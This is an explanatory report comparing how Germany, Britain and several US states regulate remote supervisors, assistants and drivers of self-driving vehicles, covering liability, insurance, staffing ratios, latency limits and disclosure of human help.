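The defence is much stronger if the company publishes the amount of human help next to the claim, in terms a buyer can understand. A delivery company might write: "Last month our robots completed 92% of trips without help. On the rest, a person in Colombia chose a route or steered." The figure should include help from everyone, wherever they work, and should cover ordinary service, not just the best sites. Presto's 95% rate left out the overseas workers, and by the company's later figures, only certain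 restaurants achieved it.

Companies should also say whether a person moves the robot or only advises it, because a robot that needs steering on 8% of trips is less capable than one that needs only advice on 8%. Demonstration videos should carry similar labels, as 1X's launch video did.

A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its intervention rate secret, but it can still disclose that people help and describe what they do, as Waymo does. If it withholds the rate, it should avoid phrases such as "full autonomy" or "without human intervention", because buyers and investors cannot check those claims without it.

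## Laws on remote supervisors in Germany, Britain and the United States

Road-traffic law determines whether a person has to watch or help a self-driving car, and who pays if that person makes a mistake. Germany's Road Traffic Act sets out the remote supervisor's duties. Britain has made a licensed company responsible for overseeing each driverless journey, but has left most of the details to later regulations. US rules vary by state and mostly bind the company that holds the permit.

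### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads within approved operating areas. Its Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who provides remote assistance and can switch off the automated driving function or approve a manoeuvre for the vehicle to carry out.

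The Act doesn't require the supervisor to watch a vehicle constantly. A vehicle qualifies only if it can drive in its area without a driver or permanent monitoring.

If a driverless taxi in Germany can pass a digger only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition, then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it doesn't endanger traffic. For other problems that the software can't solve, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle still carries out itself.

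If passing cars hid the bus's lights from the remote agent in the Austin school bus case, the condition about data would have legally required a German supervisor not to release the car. A screen that offered only "yes" and "no" would be poorly suited to that duty.

The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. The seven American companies promised Senator Markey the same kind of check, but this law requires it. The check can't catch a hazard that the vehicle's sensors have missed.

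The supervisor's other duties also begin with a signal from the vehicle. The supervisor must deactivate the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, assess the vehicle's reports about its condition, and contact the passengers immediately if it enters a minimal risk condition. A supervisor who missed a problem that the vehicle did not report has probably not breached any of these duties.

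Germany's definition of a minimal risk condition is stricter than SAE International's because it requires the vehicle to stop in the safest place possible and turn on its hazard lights. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), which sets out the detailed rules, requires the supervisor to investigate why the vehicle stopped before letting it continue, and to document the result. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, someone must remove it immediately, and the supervisor may investigate afterwards.

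That is sensible for one car but could be slow for a fleet. If all 1,593 stoppages during the San Francisco blackout had counted as minimal risk conditions, supervisors would have had to investigate and document every one.

### Qualifications, staffing and insurance

German supervisors need much better qualifications than American remote assistants. A German supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering, complete the manufacturer's training, and hold a driving licence for the class of vehicle being supervised. More than three penalty points disqualify a supervisor.

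An engineering degree seems a poor test of whether someone can recognise a bus's flashing lights. The regulation reduces this problem by letting the supervisor use helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. Helpers need annual training that ends with a practical test on simulated breakdowns, and those who approve manoeuvres also need a driving licence. In a large service, the helpers would probably answer most requests.

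The regulation's staffing provisions don't limit how many vehicles one supervisor may look after. But the keeper (for a taxi, the company that runs it) must prove that someone can at all times deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre. The authority must withdraw its approval of the operating area if this is no longer assured. A long backlog like San Francisco's could therefore lead to a German operator losing that approval, although a single exceptional blackout might not.

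The keeper is also the main target for compensation claims, because it is liable even when it is not at fault. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, explains that the only general exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, and that a software fault doesn't normally count. For automated vehicles, this liability is capped at €10 million for personal injury, twice the usual limit.

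In Germany, every vehicle must have liability insurance, and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer. The 2021 reform extended the compulsory cover to the technical supervisor. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) point out in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the law puts responsibility mainly on keepers and seems aimed at commercial ones, because a private owner could hardly meet its demands.

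German claimants also have a right to evidence that customers of Cruise or Tau lacked. The vehicle's keeper must record when and how often a supervisor releases a manoeuvre, the connection's latency, and every command sent to the vehicle. After an accident, anyone with a claim can demand the records they need to pursue it.

These rules have had little practical testing. Germany's vehicle authority said in April 2026 that no vehicle in the country held a Level 4 operating permit. Companies were running test vehicles under separate permits, which require a technical supervisor on site and constant monitoring of the vehicle. Those tests can't show how well the law works when one supervisor oversees many vehicles without seeing any of them directly.

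### Germany's remote drivers

Germany has had a separate regulation for remote driving since 1 December 2025, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). A person who steers a vehicle remotely counts as its driver, must follow the limits on driving hours, and may not drive a second vehicle at the same time.

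Germany requires remote drivers to be at least 21, to have held a licence from the European Union or certain neighbouring countries for three years, to be physically in Germany, and to be employed by the vehicle's keeper. A company therefore couldn't use an outside vendor in Manila, and an injured person wouldn't have to work out who employed the driver.

The desk must continuously check that the driver is present and attentive. The vehicle stops safely if the driver leaves or ignores a warning about inattention. A working attention monitor would probably have caught Rafaela Vasquez looking down at her phone in Tempe. Drivers also take a breath test for alcohol before work. By contrast, Senator Markey's office wrote in February 2026 that no American federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober.

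The regulation sets a latency limit of 0.2 seconds. This covers the time from the camera to the driver's screen plus the time from the driver's controls to the vehicle's brakes or steering. Above the limit, the driver has to slow down so that the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have done in 0.2 seconds:

adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured latency in seconds

At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If latency rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h, at which the vehicle covers the same distance during the delay.

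The system then repeats the calculation from the new speed for as long as the connection stays too slow. A steady delay of 0.25 seconds would bring the vehicle down from 50 km/h to 40, then 32, then 26, and eventually close to walking pace. A vehicle whose delay stays only slightly over the limit can therefore move out of the way but can't finish its trip.

Waymo's latency in the United States is 150 milliseconds each way, or 300 milliseconds in total, and more if Waymo's figure leaves out camera and screen delays. That would exceed the German limit if Waymo's staff drove the cars remotely. The limit doesn't apply to technical supervisors, whose vehicles brake on their own.

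Remote driving may not exceed 80 km/h (50 mph). The vehicle must have its own emergency braking and must stop itself safely if the connection fails. A notice on the side window must identify it as remotely driven and give an emergency telephone number. Passengers must get a signal when remote driving begins and a continuous indication while it lasts.

The law firm CMS thinks Germany's remote-driving regulation lets one person watch several automated vehicles and take over whichever needs help. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* gives the example of a remote driver who steers a delivery van past roadworks for a few seconds and then hands it back to its software. CMS's reading is fair, because the regulation forbids driving two vehicles at once but doesn't forbid watching them.

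However, the regulation treats a person as the driver while they are steering or *have to* steer. If two vans needed someone to take over at the same moment, the same person could arguably be the driver of both and break the rule by having too many vans to watch. A company that adopts CMS's arrangement would be wise to ensure each van can wait safely.

The regulation expires on 30 November 2030. Until then, keepers must pay for independent research into how remote driving affects road safety and remote drivers, with a final report after three years. The research should produce better public evidence about workload than American companies have volunteered so far.

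### Britain's licensed operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 begins with a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while its equipment, not a person, controls it, and without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A taxi that needed a remote employee to watch the road and brake would fail the test.

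The government must also write safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

The Act separates cars with a "user in charge", someone on board who could take over, from those with "no user in charge", such as driverless taxis. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer, is responsible for how a driverless taxi drives. A licensed operator oversees the taxi's journeys and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. One company can hold both roles.

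A British operator has a broader duty than a German supervisor, who mainly responds to signals, because the British Act uses the word "detecting". If a taxi stalled without requesting help, the operator couldn't easily use the lack of a request as a defence. The duty falls on the company, which may meet it with software, more staff or both. The Act sets no staffing ratio or latency limit.

Britain also made it an offence for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. This offence fits the Cruise case almost exactly, while American prosecutors had to use a general law on false records.

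Two further offences concern marketing and carry a maximum penalty of two years in prison. The government can reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and a business commits an offence if it uses them to market any other vehicle. It is also an offence to promote an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself.

In 2025, the British government proposed reserving terms such as "self-driving". Under such a rule, Tesla could have trouble using the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in Britain, although California's motor vehicle department accepted it. The offences cover only road vehicles, so they wouldn't help someone misled about a humanoid robot for the home. They also target exaggerated claims of autonomy rather than of human oversight.

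An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim without proof that anyone was at fault. This applies even if the vehicle was only a partial cause, for example if a remote worker's wrong answer also contributed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible.

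The British government said in 2025 that it planned to allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and put the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full licensing system for driverless operators doesn't yet exist.

### British advice on remote driving

The 2024 Act did not settle the law on remote driving, where a person controls the vehicle from outside it. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform in England and Wales, had found in *Remote Driving* (2023) that British law didn't expressly require a driver to be inside the vehicle, which left companies unsure whether remote driving was legal.

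As a first step, the Commission advised banning remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver was on board or the company had special permission. In the longer term, it wanted the companies to be licensed. The remote driver would generally have the same legal responsibilities as any other driver.

The Commission made an exception for faults beyond the driver's control, such as a lost connection or defective equipment. The company would answer for those, and could face penalties or prosecution in serious cases. This protects the driver from taking the blame when the screen freezes. Good logs would still be needed, because a bystander may not be able to tell whether the driver reacted late or received the picture late.

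Victims would receive compensation whether or not the remote driver had made a mistake. The Commission also advised against allowing people abroad to drive British vehicles until international agreements made enforcement practical. Enforcement is a better reason for a location rule than distance, because British police can't easily breathalyse or arrest a driver in another country, however good the connection is.

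### The American states

In the United States, federal law mostly covers the vehicle, while the states license drivers and decide who pays after a crash. Remote assistance does not fit neatly under either federal or state law, because the assistant's screen is arguably part of the vehicle's equipment, but the assistant has some of a driver's responsibilities.

Florida has the clearest rule on who can be a remote operator, requiring the person to be in the United States and hold an American driving licence. Senator Markey's office called Florida the only state with a location requirement, but its letter relied on Goodall's 2020 paper, so the claim may be out of date.

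Florida's definition covers people who engage or monitor a vehicle remotely. A company could argue that its assistants abroad do neither, because they only answer queries sent by the car. That argument is plausible when the query is purely factual, such as one about a bus, but weaker when the assistant chooses the car's path.

California's DMV adopted rules in 2018 for testing cars with nobody on board. Each "remote operator" needed training and the right class of driving licence. The company had to keep a communication link with the car and monitor its status continuously, but the rules didn't limit how many cars one operator could supervise. In 2025, the DMV proposed separate definitions for remote drivers and remote assistants, which should make it easier to give them different duties.

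California sets two fixed response times, but neither covers a car's request for help. Under the state law AB 1777, a company must answer its hotline for first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the police can issue a notice to the manufacturer, so the remote worker doesn't get a ticket.

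Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring commercial driverless services to get state authorisation. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, after driverless taxis got in the way of first responders. Texas has no known limit on staffing ratios or latency. An emergency response plan is useful only if the company has enough staff to carry it out. Waymo had a hotline in San Francisco, but a dispatcher still spent 53 minutes on one call.

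### California's freeway ban

A state that issues permits can quickly restrict a service without first proving who was at fault. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on the state's freeways. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

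The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard. It had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, when Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. Waymo had resumed the rides in late July. The company said the latest incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

The published reasons concern how the cars responded to roadworks and police, not anything remote staff did. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and handle such situations. The ban is still relevant to remote supervision because the DMV acted within a week and let the cars keep running on ordinary streets. The DMV could presumably limit a company with too few remote staff in a similar way, but it would need to know the waiting times, which companies don't publish.

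### Federal proposals

As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have passed a law setting any licence, location, staffing or latency rule for remote operators. In March 2026, Markey told Axios that he was working on a law "to impose strong, enforceable regulations" on remote assistance. Congressman Kevin Mullin's proposal in July concerned emergencies more broadly.

Markey wants staff kept in the United States for security as well as latency. His office warned that a hostile group could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. This overstates what an assistant can do if the software rejects dangerous instructions, but an attacker could still cause serious trouble just by telling hundreds of cars to wait at junctions, as the blackout showed. Strict access controls would help against this wherever the staff were.

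### One wrong answer in three countries

In a hypothetical accident involving the taxi at the digger from the earlier example, a remote assistant tells the taxi that the shoulder is clear, the sensors miss an open trench, and a passenger breaks a wrist. In this scenario, the taxi has all the necessary permits and, in Britain, the 2024 Act is fully in force.

| | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
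| Who pays first | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The taxi's insurer, without proof of fault | The taxi company or its insurer, usually after a settlement or judgment |
| Who may have to pay afterwards | The manufacturer, or a careless supervisor | The developer, operator or anyone else at fault | A staffing vendor or equipment supplier |
| Is the assistant exposed? | Yes, if careless, but insurance covers the claim | Yes, if careless, but the employer normally pays | Yes, if careless, but the employer normally pays |

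In Germany, the passenger can claim directly from the insurer. The keeper is liable for the vehicle's operation, whether the assistant, the software or both were wrong. The passenger could also sue the assistant, but would have to prove that the assistant carelessly breached the supervisor's duties.

The insurer may try to recover its money from the manufacturer. The parliament's research service says these claims often fail because insurers can't get enough data or prove what was wrong with the software. A new European directive should help, since it explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and Germany's version was still a ministry draft in May.

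In Britain, the passenger also claims from the insurer. The assistant's answer doesn't defeat the claim, because the taxi was driving itself and was at least part of the cause. The insurer could then argue that the operator had trained the assistant badly or that the developer should have detected the trench. The passenger wouldn't have to wait for these arguments to finish, which could take years.

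In California, the passenger would normally have to show negligence or a defective product. State law would help, because it requires businesses that carry paying passengers to use the utmost care. The company must also have at least $5 million in insurance or equivalent security, so it could probably pay for a broken wrist. But the passenger might need the assistant's screen recording to prove the case, and might have to sue to get it.

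California could still be the most expensive of the three for a company that behaved badly. A jury can add punitive damages, as one in Florida did against Tesla, while German law doesn't provide for them. The German and British systems are better for a passenger with an ordinary injury who wants to be paid quickly.

If the remote worker had been steering the taxi when it went into the trench, the keeper's insurer in Germany would still pay first. But the worker would be in a worse position, because the law presumes that a driver was at fault, and the worker would have to prove they had taken proper care. The required insurance covers a remote driver's liability, which reduces the worker's financial risk.

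In Britain, the change could also hurt the passenger. A taxi under a person's control isn't driving itself, so the 2018 Act wouldn't guarantee compensation without fault. The passenger would have to rely on an ordinary negligence claim, which might fail if the connection had frozen and the worker had done nothing wrong. The Law Commission's proposal would close this gap. Until that becomes law, a British passenger's compensation could depend on whether the operator drew a path or steered.

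The worker could also be prosecuted in all three countries, whoever compensated the passenger, and insurance can't protect them from losing their job. Negligently injuring someone is a crime in Germany, and a remote driver in Britain could commit ordinary driving offences. An assistant who made one honest mistake would be much harder to prosecute than a remote driver who was drunk.

### Should the law set fixed numbers?

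The three countries have mostly avoided limits on how many cars one person may supervise.

| Role or place | Staffing ratio | Latency limit | Driving licence | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German technical supervisor | None in the staffing rules | No figure in the Act | Required, plus an engineering qualification | None in the staffing rules |
| German remote driver | One vehicle at a time | 0.2 seconds, or a lower speed | European, held for 3 years | Germany |
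| British licensed operator | None in the Act | None in the Act | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| California, 2018 testing rules | None | None | Required | None |
| Florida | None known | None known | American | United States |
| Texas | None known | None known | None known | None known |

A fixed ratio would be easy to check, because an inspector could count the cars and the people on duty without seeing a company's software. A limit would also stop a company from quietly giving each worker more cars to save money. After an accident, a claimant could point to a broken limit instead of paying experts to argue about how many cars a reasonable company would have assigned.

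A remote driver can't look away from one car to steer another, so the right ratio is obviously one driver per car. There is also a fairly good case for limiting how many vehicles one person monitors. Someone who has to notice trouble without being alerted can watch only a limited number of screens, and in the drone experiments most delay came from operators overlooking a vehicle.

The case for a fixed limit on cars per supervisor is much weaker for remote assistance, where the workload depends on how often cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. Olsen and Wood's participants could keep between one and nine simulated robots active, depending on the robots and the maze. A limit that suited one taxi company could be dangerously loose for another and needlessly expensive for a third. A fixed limit would also give companies less reason to improve their software, since they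 would need the same number of staff even if their cars needed half as much help.

Two services that comply with the same ratio of agents to cars can have different waiting times, because the size of the pool also matters. Waymo's ratio in February was one agent for every 43 cars. At that ratio, and with the earlier assumptions of a request every 38 minutes per car and 20 seconds per answer, requests in a service with 43 cars and one agent would wait 12 seconds on average, and about 15% would wait more than half a minute. In a service with 3,000 cars and 70 agents, hardly any would wait at all.

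Even a large service could be overwhelmed if hundreds of cars needed help at once. Waymo's ratio of cars to remote agents in February wasn't obviously reckless, but a blackout two months earlier had overwhelmed its agents. A limit on cars per agent low enough to prevent that would leave most agents idle on a normal evening.

A maximum waiting time would therefore be a better rule for remote assistance. A regulator could, for instance, require companies to answer within 30 seconds 99% of requests from cars stopped in a traffic lane, measured every hour, and to take cars off the road when they can't. Zoox says it can already reduce the number of taxis available when its staff get too busy. Germany's requirement that help be possible at all times has a similar aim, but it sets no time limit, so the meaning of "possible" is open to dispute.

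Agents can keep waiting times short by answering carelessly, and wrongly answering "No" to a question about a school bus is worse than taking longer to answer "Yes". The company would therefore also need to report wrong answers, and a regulator would have to check a sample of answers against the recordings.

Latency limits are easier to defend when a person is driving, and Germany's rule is a good one because it links delay to speed. The exact limit is more debatable. It is somewhat below the 300 milliseconds that earlier research linked to worse driving, but it doesn't separately account for variation in the delay.

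Applying the same limit to assistance would achieve little. It would rule out Waymo's connections to both its American and Philippine agents, yet an agent with a faster connection could still take 20 seconds to give a wrong answer. A limit on the age of the images that agents base their answers on would be more useful.

Licence and location rules are simple to enforce but are only a rough guide to competence, as the mistake in Austin by an agent in Michigan showed. Location rules are still justified because they help the authorities enforce the law, especially against remote drivers, whom the police may need to test or prosecute. For remote assistants, a regulator could instead require the company to keep recordings where the regulator can obtain them and to accept full responsibility for staff abroad.
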